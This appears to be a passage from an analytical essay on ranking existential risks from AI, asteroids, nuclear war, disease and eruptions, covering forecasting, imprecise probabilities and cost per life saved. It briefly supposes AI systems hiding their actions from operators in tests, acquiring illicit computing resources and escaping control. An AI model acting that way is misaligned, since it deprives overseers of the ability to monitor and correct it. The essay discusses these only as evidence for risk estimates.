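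Larger errors are easier to find. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a forecaster who gives a 1 per cent chance to events whose real probability is one in a million. If 300 independent events each had a 1 per cent chance, the probability that none would happen would be about 5 per cent, so the forecaster's figures would already look doubtful after 300 questions without an event. It would take about 30,000 questions to raise the same doubt about someone who said 1 in 10,000.

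Narayanan and Kapoor therefore exaggerate how hard it is to detect a habit of overestimating rare events. Their stronger objection is that skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Nobody should believe an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The 2022 tournament gives this objection some support, because participants' accuracy on near-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risk.

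They also argue that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives a forecaster an infinite penalty if an event they assigned zero probability happens, so they think an uncertain forecaster will rationally report the higher end of a range. But if a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be one in a million or 1 in 100, the best report is the average, about 1 in 200, which is half the top of the range. That is also the right figure to bet on, as with an urn of uncertain contents, so the scoring rule has not inflated it.

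### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom because of a high estimate. They therefore examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk. One reason they give is that people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They leave out most reasons for underestimation, because nobody is proposing restrictions based on a low estimate.

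Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Someone who wants to dismiss a warning of human extinction therefore needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants others to take it seriously. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even Ord's asteroid figure of 1 in 1,000,000 a century exceeds that limit and so would deserve attention, although a risk per flight is hardly comparable to a risk per century.

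These two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Price discusses when to take a danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor discuss when to use coercion. An official could fund research and monitoring on weak evidence but demand much better evidence for a ban. The positions do conflict if only a ban would work and good evidence would arrive too late, a possibility Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. In that case, waiting for an explanation that all reasonable people agree with means accepting the risk.

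Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments choose policies that suit a range of possible risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Readers replied that such policies should also work well if the risk is high. To check this, someone has to say how high the range goes, which means naming a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They may be right, but this is another judgement about a future without precedent, and it needs the kind of support they ask of others.

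### Whether evidence can bring the estimates together

The LessWrong essay argues instead that the probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, meaning that it stays roughly the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. This is because observations of orbits bear directly on the probability and push everyone towards the same narrow range. A probability can be canonical even if the event has never happened before. When a reader described a planet that nothing had ever struck, whose inhabitants saw a Moon-sized body heading towards them, the author agreed that they could predict the result from physics. But for AI, people disagree even about what mechanism would produce a catastrophe.

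The author illustrates such a disagreement with two comparisons. Bostrom has likened developing superintelligent AI to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without such AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI's dangers, replied with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. The author uses these as examples of frameworks and does not claim that they represent everything the two men think.

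In the essay's mathematical model, a framework is like a programming language, and a hypothesis is a program that generates a possible history of the world. Shorter programs get higher starting probabilities, and each additional bit of length halves the probability. A history in which AI escapes control might take a short program in one language and a long one in another, so people who use different languages start with different odds. Evidence then changes the odds according to Bayes' rule:

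$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous} \mid E)}{P(\text{safe} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(E \mid \text{safe})}$$

If both hypotheses predict the evidence *E* equally well, the last fraction is 1 and nobody's odds change. Someone who started at 9 to 1 in favour of danger stays there, and so does someone who started at 1 to 9. The author calls this "evidential screening" and claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not remove the disagreement.

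That claim holds only for some hypotheses. If the dangerous hypothesis gives advanced AI a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the probability of a thousand years without one is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A thousand such years would therefore shift the odds towards safety by a factor of about 23,000, but five would shift them by only about 5 per cent, and not at all if the danger starts only when AI reaches abilities it doesn't yet have. The claim is therefore nearly right about the next few years, which matter most for current policy.

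But researchers can learn from more than the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose the dangerous hypothesis gives a 60 per cent probability that capable AI systems will hide their actions from their operators in tests, and the safe hypothesis gives 20 per cent. Observing this behaviour would triple the odds of the dangerous hypothesis, and not observing it would halve them. Defenders of the safe hypothesis could later revise it to predict the behaviour too, but that would usually make it more complicated, and under the essay's own rule complicated hypotheses start with lower probabilities.

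The same reader thought that the world already contains more than enough information about algorithms, economics and politics for an ideal reasoner to settle the question. The author answered that information helps only if it favours one hypothesis over another, and that it can't do so if both predict the same present.

This is true, but one can construct such a pair for asteroids too. "Gravity always works as it does now" and "gravity works as it does now until 2040 and then stops" both fit every observation ever made. Astronomers ignore the second hypothesis because it is contrived, but no observation can confirm that judgement before 2040. The asteroid estimate therefore also depends on starting assumptions, though no reasonable person disputes them. People who study AI disagree about which hypotheses are contrived. As with reference classes, asteroids and AI differ in degree, though the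 difference is very large.

The author's mathematical model does limit how far reasonable frameworks can disagree. Their odds can differ by at most a factor of 2 for each bit it takes to translate between their languages, counting both directions. Twenty bits, less than three letters of ordinary computer text, already allow a factor of about a million. The author expects translation between real frameworks to take far more than that, so the limit rules out almost no disagreement.

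According to the essay, estimates may also fail to converge because the same event can push people in opposite directions. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software, one person may conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's control over it, while another expects the scare to make governments act in time. The essay models the gap between their estimates as a random walk, in which each observation either widens or narrows it. With steps of equal size, if 45 per cent of observations widen the gap, closing it takes on average ten times as many observations as it would if all of them narrowed it. If more than half widen it, it may never close.

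This example, however, combines the question of what the model can do with the question of how governments will respond. The response becomes visible within a few years, and if governments do nothing, the person who expected them to act has lost a reason for optimism. Splitting an event into parts this way won't always produce agreement, but it can turn a disagreement about what the event means into one that later observations can settle.

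### When a loss counts as permanent

The other argument concerns the definition of existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A loss is permanent if, after some time, recovery never happens. No finite stretch of history can establish this, because recovery could still come later. Suppose a computer program reads simulated futures and must label each one a catastrophe or not after a finite number of years. For any future it labels a catastrophe, there is another possible future that is identical until the program assigns its label and then recovers. The program will give both the same label, so it must get one wrong.

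The paper also proves that reducing such errors requires a longer, more complicated definition, and that some of the added detail can't come from computation or data. People have to supply it from their own views about what counts as a loss. The choice is then between a simple definition that misclassifies some futures and a complicated one that depends on its writer's views.

It is doubtful that this matters in practice. The proof sets a minimum on errors, but that minimum halves with every bit added to the definition, and for a definition of only 100 bits it is around 1 in 10³⁰ or lower. A real definition may produce much larger errors, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

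An event can have an exact probability even if nobody could ever confirm that it had happened. Suppose a gambler starts with one coin, stakes one coin at a time, and has a 60 per cent chance of winning each bet. The chance that he never goes broke is exactly 1 in 3, although no finite number of bets can prove that he never will. If he still has money after a thousand bets, he will almost certainly have so much that ruin is extremely unlikely, so his chance of lasting a thousand bets is very close to his chance of never going broke. Whether a collapsed civilisation becomes less likely to recover as time passes is an open question about history and economics, not computability.

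The argument also applies to asteroids as much as to AI. Every row of Ord's table is a probability of existential catastrophe, and the asteroid row includes an impact whose survivors never rebuild, so it is just as hard to define a permanent loss there. Replacing "permanent" with a fixed period removes the infinite wait for both risks. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked about a collapse lasting at least a million years. Extinction avoids most of the difficulty because the last human dies at a definite time.

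### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

The essay's remedy is for people with rival frameworks to agree on something observable that must come before a catastrophe, and on which way it would move their estimates. Its examples are an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself and, for a new pandemic, sustained transmission between humans. Both sides have to commit before they see the result, because otherwise one could treat the same event as a disaster narrowly avoided and the other as proof that the safeguards work.

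Watching for warning signs may not narrow the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, even one of the best signs was expected to bring little agreement, mainly because the sceptics thought it very unlikely to appear. Its absence should substantially lower the concerned group's estimate only if its members accept that a catastrophe couldn't happen without that warning.

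## When one uncertain probability can be ranked above another

We can know that one risk is larger than another without knowing the size of either, but only if the two probabilities refer to comparable outcomes and the uncertainty about them can't reverse their order.

### What has to match

In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), a reply to Beard and colleagues, Seth Baum of GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, points out that every such probability depends on a minimum severity. Beard and colleagues set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while other studies set it at extinction. If *S* is the severity of an event and *M* is the minimum, then

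$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{event}) \times P(S \geq M \mid \text{event})$$

Raising the minimum death toll makes a disaster from any cause less likely to reach it, but by different amounts for different causes, so the ranking can change. This is why superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could judge nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but less likely to kill everyone.

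Definitions of lesser disasters vary even more. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, Bostrom and Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as the threshold for a global catastrophe, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would meet the lower threshold but would have to kill 40 times as many to meet the higher one.

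Some definitions also involve a value judgement. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), replying to Baum in *Existential Risk Assessment*, wrote that the definition of "existential catastrophe" can involve one. Two people might agree on the probability of a permanent world dictatorship but give different probabilities of existential catastrophe, because only one of them thinks humanity would have lost most of its potential under such a dictatorship.

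Two risks can sometimes be ranked even when their estimates use different definitions or periods. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a cause can't be more likely to produce extinction than to produce existential catastrophe. If AI is more likely to cause extinction than an asteroid is to cause any existential catastrophe, AI ranks higher on either definition. Similarly, if one risk is larger over 78 years than another is over 100 years, it is also larger over 100 years, because adding 22 years can't reduce it. But if the risk that seems larger has the broader definition or the longer period, that difference could explain the ranking, as when someone compares existential catastrophe from AI with extinction from nuclear war.

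The two figures should also assume the same policies. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep working to reduce each risk about as hard as they did when it was assessed. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better government, although economic growth could also make the world more fragile. Ord's figures allow for people recognising the danger and doing more to reduce it. Suppose extra effort would cut the risk from AI from 6 to 3 per cent and the risk from pandemics from 4 to 2 per cent. AI is the larger risk either way, but someone who took an AI figure that allows for the extra effort and a business-as-usual figure for pandemics would compare 3 per cent with 4 and wrongly rank pandemics higher.

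The ranking can also depend on how an analyst classifies catastrophes with several causes. Beard and colleagues note that a global catastrophe tends to involve an initial disaster, a wider collapse that spreads it around the world, and a failure to limit the damage. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe from AI alone, 1 per cent from nuclear war alone, and 1 per cent from a nuclear war that starts because an AI system reports an attack that isn't happening. Counting the mixed case under AI makes AI appear twice as dangerous as nuclear war, and counting it under nuclear war does the reverse. Counting it under both gives 2 per cent each, which is how much the total would fall if either cause disappeared, but the two figures then add up to 4 per cent when the total is only 3.

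None of these ways of counting is wrong in itself. Baum advises analysts to keep in mind how people will use their work. For example, an official deciding whether to allow AI in early-warning systems needs a separate figure for the mixed case. He also thinks analysts don't always need to quantify a risk, since an action that reduces it and has no downside is worth taking however large or small the risk is.

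### Credences without a single number

Even when two estimates match in all these respects, it may be a mistake to treat each as one exact number. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues this using a choice between two charities, one that distributes bed nets against malaria and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Saving lives with bed nets might increase or reduce the future population, and it's even less clear whether a larger population would be good. Mogensen thinks assigning a precise probability to each of these possibilities would "radically understate the depth of our uncertainty".

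A person's beliefs can be represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. The set is like a committee whose members each assign exact probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. Under a rule called maximality, the person prefers one option to another only if every member gives it the higher expected value. The same rule can rank risks. AI ranks above nuclear war if every member gives AI the higher probability, but if the members disagree about which is more probable, neither ranks above the other.

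Being unable to rank two risks is different from judging them equally probable. Suppose nuclear war has a probability of exactly 4 per cent and the committee's figures for AI run from 1 to 9 per cent. If the two risks were tied, raising the nuclear figure to 4.1 per cent would rank nuclear war higher. Here it would not, because the figures for AI would still fall on both sides of 4.1 per cent.

Mogensen acknowledges that the maximality rule has a drawback when there are three or more options. The same drawback affects the ranking of risks. Suppose nuclear war stays at 4 per cent and there are only two members. One gives AI 9 per cent and pandemics 1 per cent, while the other gives AI 1 per cent and pandemics 9 per cent. Neither AI nor pandemics ranks above nuclear war for both members, so comparing the risks in pairs seems to leave nuclear war as a candidate for the largest. Yet nuclear war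 isn't the largest risk for either member. To find out which risks could be the largest, one has to compare all of them together for each member.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, objects to exact numbers because they are arbitrary, not because they are hard to produce: nothing in the evidence favours one exact number over many others. But he thinks comparison is sometimes possible without precision. People know, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing the exact height of either.

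DiGiovanni gives two conditions for trusting an intuitive comparison. The person should understand the mechanisms that produce the outcomes, and there should be a history of success in similar cases. Someone deciding whether to eat a sandwich meets both conditions. DiGiovanni then applies them to strategies, such as working on AI safety, judged by their consequences for everyone, everywhere and for all time. He concludes that nobody can justify preferring one strategy to another on those grounds alone.

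That conclusion doesn't directly apply to a table of risks, because ranking AI above asteroids as a cause of extinction this century doesn't require working out whether preventing extinction would be good for the rest of the universe. The conditions are still a useful check on intuition. Astronomers predicting an orbit meet both, but people judging the chance of a nuclear war or an AI takeover meet neither, so a strong feeling that one is more likely than the other is weak evidence without an argument.

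### Replies to the case for imprecision

One long-standing reply is that someone who won't compare options can lose money for certain. Suppose Ann holds a ticket that pays £100 if one event happens, and can't say whether she would prefer a £100 ticket on a second event. She might swap her ticket for the second one, then swap that for a ticket on the first event that pays only £99. DiGiovanni, who attributes this argument to Gustafsson, answers that it relies on the principle that a choice should depend only on what still lies ahead. He finds this principle much less plausible than his own premises. Without it, Ann can refuse the last swap because she remembers what she started with.

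A more damaging objection, which DiGiovanni attributes to Ngo, is that ordinary decisions have the same defects. Nobody can list everything that might happen after eating a sandwich, yet nobody concludes that eating one can't be compared with starving. DiGiovanni replies that comparison fails only when the answer changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. This test is sensible, but applying it requires deciding which ways of filling them in are reasonable. The ends of a range of probabilities can be as arbitrary as a single probability. Mogensen mentions a partial remedy, which is to use a set that probabilities belong to by degrees, so that it has no sharp boundary.

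According to DiGiovanni, Lewis argues that intuitions about which risk is larger are worth following even if they are only slightly better than chance. If they are right 55 per cent of the time, following them beats tossing a coin. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence that intuitions are even this accurate on such large questions, and that they may instead reflect which dangers happened to come to mind.

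In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for the best criticism of DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, and the judges saw some promise in the winning ones but did not significantly change their minds (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, so their verdict is weak evidence that the essays failed. Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay that challenges the argument by considering third options and mixed ones, in which a person lets chance decide what to do. A larger prize for an outstanding reply remains unclaimed.

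Another entry, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, bears more clearly on risk rankings. DiGiovanni's standard is what a better-informed version of ourselves would conclude, and the essay argues that we can learn that conclusion indirectly. If a reliable astronomer told us that comets are more dangerous than asteroids, we would have good reason to believe it without seeing any probabilities. It is harder to find such a reliable expert for AI, since nobody has shown that they judge extinction risk well.

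The dispute over whether to use precise credences or ranges of probabilities affects a ranking only when the ranges overlap. If every probability in one range is higher than every probability in another, someone who chooses one number from each will get the same order whichever numbers they choose. If the ranges overlap, they will still get an order, but a different and equally reasonable choice of numbers could reverse it.

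### Ranges that do not overlap

The simplest test is interval dominance, which ranks one risk above another if the first risk's lowest admissible probability is higher than the second's highest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) defines the same condition for expected values, requiring one interval to lie entirely to the right of the other.

The table gives ranges from Ord, Salotti and the Forecasting Research Institute's two projects on existential risk. The lowest figures are for extinction, and some of the highest are for existential catastrophe. This mismatch is harmless because it can only make the test harder to pass.

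| Cause | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.088% (superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores) | 20% (concerned group, 2023) |
| Disease | 0.012% (superforecasters) | 3.3% (Ord, engineered pandemics) |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% (superforecasters) | 0.55% (nuclear experts) |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.0043% (superforecasters) | 0.01% (Ord, all natural causes) |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 0.0000003% (Salotti) | 0.0001% (Ord) |

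*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), which applies interval dominance to the control of an invasive species, describes a quick way to read such a table. The method is to find the option with the best worst case and discard every option whose range doesn't reach that value. Here the highest lower bound is AI's 0.088 per cent. The ranges for disease and nuclear weapons extend past it, so any of the three could be the largest risk. Asteroids and natural causes other than disease can't be the largest, because their ranges end below 0.088 per cent.

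Asteroids rank last by a wide margin among the dangers in the table. Even the lowest figure for disease is 120 times Ord's figure for asteroid impacts. Ord and colleagues recommend allowing for a mistake in the astronomers' argument. If the chance of a mistake is 1 in 100, this raises the asteroid figure to about 0.00125 per cent, which is still a tenth of the lowest figure for disease.

The ranking of natural causes as a whole is less secure, because the survival bound allows a risk of up to about 0.11 per cent a century, which is higher than the lowest estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Ranking natural causes below the others requires accepting Ord's or the superforecasters' judgement that the true risk is well below that bound.

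The result also depends on which probabilities an imprecise credence includes. It should include those that the evidence leaves open, whether or not anyone has published them, and exclude those that nobody can defend. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report put the risk from AI below one in a million, and a few tournament participants put it at zero. If those figures are included, the range for AI overlaps even with the range for asteroids. But it is hard to see what evidence could justify zero. Defending a figure below one in a million would require arguments that a takeover can't happen, and those arguments would have to be almost certainly correct.

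Some ranges are so wide that they overlap with nearly all others. Beard and colleagues quote Love, who compared two estimates for a repeat of the great solar storm of 1859 and concluded only that the probability is "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely". Better methods could narrow such ranges, but Baum noticed that the methods Beard and colleagues rated highest for quality were also the hardest to use. Beard and colleagues agreed that there is a trade-off but maintained that researchers could easily do better on both quality and ease of use.

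### Unknowns that two risks share

Two uncertain quantities can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. If a bent coin's chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent, a ticket that pays £1 on heads is worth between 28p and 70p, and a ticket that pays 90p on heads is worth between 25p and 63p. These ranges mostly overlap, but the £1 ticket is worth more whatever the coin's chance of heads. Interval dominance doesn't rank it higher, because that rule treats the tickets as if they depended on two different coins. The maximality rule does, because it compares the tickets at each possible chance of heads.

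Risks can share an unknown in the same way. Suppose a nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of happening this century and a super-eruption has a 1 per cent chance. Either would darken the sky and ruin harvests for years, but nobody knows whether it would kill everyone. Assume the chance that it would, *q*, is the same for both and lies anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1.

| | *q* = 0.001 | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.1 |
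|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by nuclear war | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Extinction by super-eruption | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The ranges overlap between 0.0001 and 0.001, so interval dominance can't rank the two risks. But in every column, nuclear war's probability of causing an existential catastrophe is ten times the other risk's. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* allows for a refinement of this kind, in which the analyst varies the quantities that the decision doesn't affect and checks whether some options can be eliminated.

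The chance of extinction doesn't have to be exactly equal for the two events. If their probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the chances that they kill everyone are *q*₁ and *q*₂, then

$$p_1 q_1 > p_2 q_2 \quad\text{whenever}\quad \frac{q_2}{q_1} < \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

In the example, nuclear war remains the larger risk unless a super-eruption, if it occurred, would be at least ten times as likely as a nuclear war to be fatal to humanity. That seems improbable, because a war would also destroy cities and governments that an eruption would mostly leave standing.

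The margin is smaller with published figures. Hellman's lowest estimate for nuclear war is 1.98 per cent a century, and the highest rate of super-eruptions in Rougier and colleagues' interval gives 1.90 per cent. Interval dominance therefore holds for the events themselves, but only just, and Hellman's range is too narrow. With Rougier and colleagues' best estimate of 1 in 170 a century, nuclear war is at least 3.4 times as likely as a super-eruption.

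The same reasoning applies to eruptions and asteroids. A super-eruption has a probability of 1 in 480 a century at the low end of Rougier and colleagues' range, compared with 1 in 120,000 for an impact by an undiscovered asteroid more than 1 km across. Even if every such impact killed everyone, super-eruptions would be the larger threat if more than 1 in 250 of them did the same. If sky surveys are only 88 per cent complete, the required share rises to about 1 in 110. Both shares leave out comets. Nobody can confirm that so large a share of super-eruptions would kill everyone, but whether it would is a much more definite question than how probable extinction is from each cause.

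Two risks that share an unknown can be ranked without estimating it, but the parts they don't share still have to be compared. If the same influenza virus could escape from a laboratory or arise in nature, the number of deaths might be nearly the same in both cases, so the ranking would depend on which event is more likely. Fouchier and his critics differ by a factor of about 40 million on the chance of a laboratory escape. AI and nuclear war have little in common even after the initial catastrophe, since only an AI system could hunt down the survivors.

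### When medians and means disagree

A range doesn't show how likely the values near its top are. Some analysts therefore describe their uncertainty with a full distribution, but the ranking can then depend on how they summarise that distribution.

Suppose researchers have studied one risk well and put its probability at around 0.001, and know much less about another, which they put at around 0.0001. Their uncertainty about each is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. The standard deviation is 0.3 orders of magnitude for the well-studied risk and 1.2 for the obscure one. There is therefore about a two-thirds chance that the first estimate is within a factor of 2 of the true probability, and the same chance that the second is within a factor of 16.

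The middle value of each distribution is its median *m*. With a spread of *s* orders of magnitude, the mean is

$$\text{mean} = m \times e^{(s \ln 10)^2/2}$$

The mean probability is 0.0013 for the well-studied risk and 0.0045 for the obscure risk, or 0.0037 after replacing impossible values above 1 with 1. With that correction, the obscure risk's mean is almost three times as high as the well-studied risk's, even though its median is a tenth as high. If the uncertainties are independent, there is a 79 per cent chance that the well-studied risk is larger.

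The mean is the right summary for someone who has to act on a single probability, as it was for bets on the urn. By that measure, the obscure risk can rank higher even if there is a four-in-five chance that it is the smaller one, provided its probability is high enough in the remaining case.

But the mean can depend heavily on extreme values that nobody has checked. The obscure risk has only a 5 per cent chance of being above 1 in 100, but values above that level contribute more than four-fifths of its mean. If an analyst had reason to think the risk couldn't exceed 1 in 100, and lowered all the higher values to that level, the mean would fall to 0.0011 and the order would change again. A bell curve fitted to the middle of someone's beliefs gives no reason to accept or reject that limit. An analyst who can't decide between the two versions has a mean between 0.0011 and 0.0037. That range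 includes the figure for the well-studied risk, so the analyst can't rank the two.

Published medians could hide a reversal like this. The superforecasters' median for extinction by nuclear weapons is about six times their median for extinction by disease. If their uncertainty were lognormal, with a factor of 2 for nuclear weapons and a factor of 8 for disease, disease would have the higher mean.

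### Which pairs can be ranked

The remaining problem is how to compare AI, nuclear weapons and disease, whose probability ranges all overlap. One possible approach is to compare only estimates from the same source, treating uncertainty about that source's judgment as common to all of them.

| Source | AI compared with nuclear weapons | AI compared with disease | Nuclear weapons compared with disease |
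|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5 times as high | 32 times as high | 6 times as high |
| Experts in each field | 5 times as high | 3 times as high | about half as high |
| Ord | 100 times as high | 3 times as high | one thirty-third as high |

AI ranks above nuclear weapons in every row, so their order would change only if a source had overestimated AI relative to nuclear weapons by a factor of 5 or more. A relative error of a factor of 3 would be enough to put disease above AI. Errors of that size are quite possible, and the three sources are not independent. Ranking AI first therefore requires assuming that mistakes about extinction mostly affect all causes alike. Even that assumption would not settle the order of nuclear weapons and disease, because the sources disagree about it.

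The next table sets out the verdict for each pair.

| Ranking for extinction this century | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI, nuclear weapons or disease above asteroids | Passes | Nobody can defend a probability near one in a million for the larger risk |
| AI or nuclear weapons above natural causes other than disease | Passes with an assumption | The natural risk is well below the limit set by human survival |
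| Disease above other natural causes | Too close to call | 0.012% against 0.01%, a smaller gap than the rounding in Ord's figures |
| Nuclear war above super-eruptions | Passes with an assumption | Super-eruptions are not several times as likely to be fatal |
| Super-eruptions above undiscovered asteroids | Passes with an assumption | More than about 1 in 250 super-eruptions would kill everyone |
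| AI above nuclear weapons or disease | Passes with an assumption | Forecasters' errors affect all causes by similar factors |
| Nuclear weapons above disease, or the reverse | Fails | The sources disagree about the order |

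## What a ranking can support when priorities are set

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that when risks differ by factors of thousands, it matters a great deal which ones people work on. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes his proposal that the world should spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. This rule applies if the risks are equally tractable, meaning that a given effort would remove the same share of each, or if nobody knows which is more tractable. On Ord's figures, the world would then spend $100,000 on AI for every dollar spent on asteroids.

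Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, puts the total cost of the search for dangerous asteroids at about $600 million. To match that in proportion to probability, the world would have had to spend $60 trillion on AI. Ord's rule doesn't require this, because people know far more about how to find asteroids than about how to make advanced AI safe. When risks differ in tractability, their probabilities alone aren't enough to decide how to divide the money.

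### What the next dollar removes

The value of spending on a risk depends on how far it lowers the probability, on what is at stake and on the cost:

$$\text{value per dollar} = \frac{\text{reduction in probability} \times \text{loss if the event happens}}{\text{cost}}$$

Suppose two programmes cost the same. One reduces a 10 per cent risk of extinction by one part in 10,000, or 0.001 percentage points. The other halves a 0.01 per cent risk, a reduction of 0.005 percentage points. The second does five times as much good, although the risk it addresses is a thousand times smaller. Eliminating the larger risk would be worth a thousand times as much as eliminating the smaller one, but neither programme can eliminate the risk it addresses.

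Returns usually diminish, because people tend to pay for the cheapest and most effective measures first. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same further share of it. The benefit of the next dollar is then proportional to *p*/*x*, where *p* is the probability and *x* is what people already spend. This ratio is ten times higher for a 1 per cent risk that attracts $100 million a year than for a 10 per cent risk that attracts $10 billion, so the next dollar does ten times as much good on the smaller, more neglected risk.

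The essay objects that Ord gives no proof of his rule and that its apparent source states it only as a conjecture. The rule does follow from the assumption about doubling, since the money does most good when *p*/*x* is the same for every risk, which makes *x* proportional to *p*. It fails under other assumptions. If four times the money removed twice as much risk, the best division would be proportional to the square of the probability, and a risk ten times as probable should get a hundred times the money.

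The essay's main criticism is that Ord devotes much of the book to probabilities and hardly any to tractability. It suggests that AI may be less tractable than biological risk, because researchers understand pathogens fairly well and the remaining problems are mostly engineering and regulation, whereas nobody can describe exactly how an AI disaster would unfold. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* puts the cost of saving a life by preventing nuclear war at $1,250. That estimate uses a figure for biological risk, $25 billion to remove 1 per cent of the risk, because its author knew of no estimate of how tractable nuclear risk is.

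The ranking also depends on the period. The superforecasters rated AI a more likely cause of extinction than nuclear weapons by 2100, but a less likely one by 2030. If a programme works for only a few years and would remove the same share of either risk, the ranking for 2100 is not the right basis for choosing between them.

### Asteroid surveys, a cheap remedy for a small risk

Asteroid impact is the best example of a low risk that deserved funding. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use asteroid surveys to argue that what matters most about people's actions today is their effect on the far future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that the surveys cost fourteen cents per life saved.

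One can reproduce that figure with five assumptions. An asteroid more than 10 km across has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of hitting the Earth within a century. Such an impact has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and advance warning reduces that chance by a twentieth. The survey cost $71 million, and 10¹⁸ people will live in the future if humanity survives. The expected number of lives saved is then

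$$10^{-6} \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \times 10^{18} = 500 \text{ million}$$

and dividing $71 million by 500 million gives about 14 cents. With Newberry's impact probability of 1 in 1.5 million, which fits the results in the 2021 paper, the cost is 21 cents.

The number of future lives affects the answer most. Greaves and MacAskill call 10¹⁸ their low estimate. It can be reached by giving humanity a one in a billion chance of settling the Solar System and ignoring every larger possibility. Their main estimate is a million times higher. Their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives assumes 10 billion people a century for a million years, all on Earth. On that estimate, the survey cost about $2,100 per life, compared with around $4,000 for saving a life with bed nets against malaria. But Newberry counts $600 million of spending instead of $71 million, which raises the survey's cost to $18,000 per life,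 more than that of bed nets.

Newberry also calculates the survey's cost per life saved without counting extinction. He assumes a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact by a body between 1 and 10 km across, an expected 1.9 billion deaths, and again a 1 in 20 chance that warning would prevent them. The result is $31,600 per life. Government programmes commonly value a life at around $9 million, so the survey was very good value by that standard even if no asteroid could kill everyone. The 1 in 20 is only a placeholder, but the conclusion would hold even if it were more than a hundred times too high.

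According to Big Think, the asteroid survey cut the estimated risk of an extinction-level impact from about 1 in 200 million a year to less than 1 in 15 billion. Nearly all of that fall came from learning that no large asteroid was on its way, which would have been true without the survey. The survey can save lives only if it finds an asteroid on a collision course and people then deflect it or prepare for it. If warning reduces the danger by a twentieth, counting the whole fall as danger removed would overstate the survey's benefit about twentyfold.

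Finding the last large asteroids would be a much worse investment than the original survey. Newberry puts the remaining chance of an impact by an asteroid above 10 km at 1 in 150 million, a hundred times lower than before the survey. He puts the cost of removing nearly all doubt at up to $1.2 billion, 17 times the original $71 million. His figure of just under $1,800 per life, for an Earthbound future, leaves out both the 1 per cent chance that an impact is fatal to humanity and the 1 in 20 chance that warning helps. Including both raises the cost to about $3.6 million per life, close to Greaves and MacAskill's result.

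The table sets these two cases beside Greaves and MacAskill's other examples, with 10¹⁴ future lives throughout.

| Spending | Chance of catastrophe this century without it | Share removed | Cost | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original asteroid survey | 1 in 150 million | 5% | $71 million | $2,100 |
| Finding the last large asteroids | 1 in 15 billion | 5% | $1.2 billion | $3.6 million |
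| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 1 in 22,000 | 1% | $250 billion | $5,500 |
| AI safety work | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $1 billion | $1 |

On these figures, an extinction-level pandemic is almost 7,000 times as likely as extinction by an asteroid, yet the original asteroid survey cost less per life saved than spending on health systems would.

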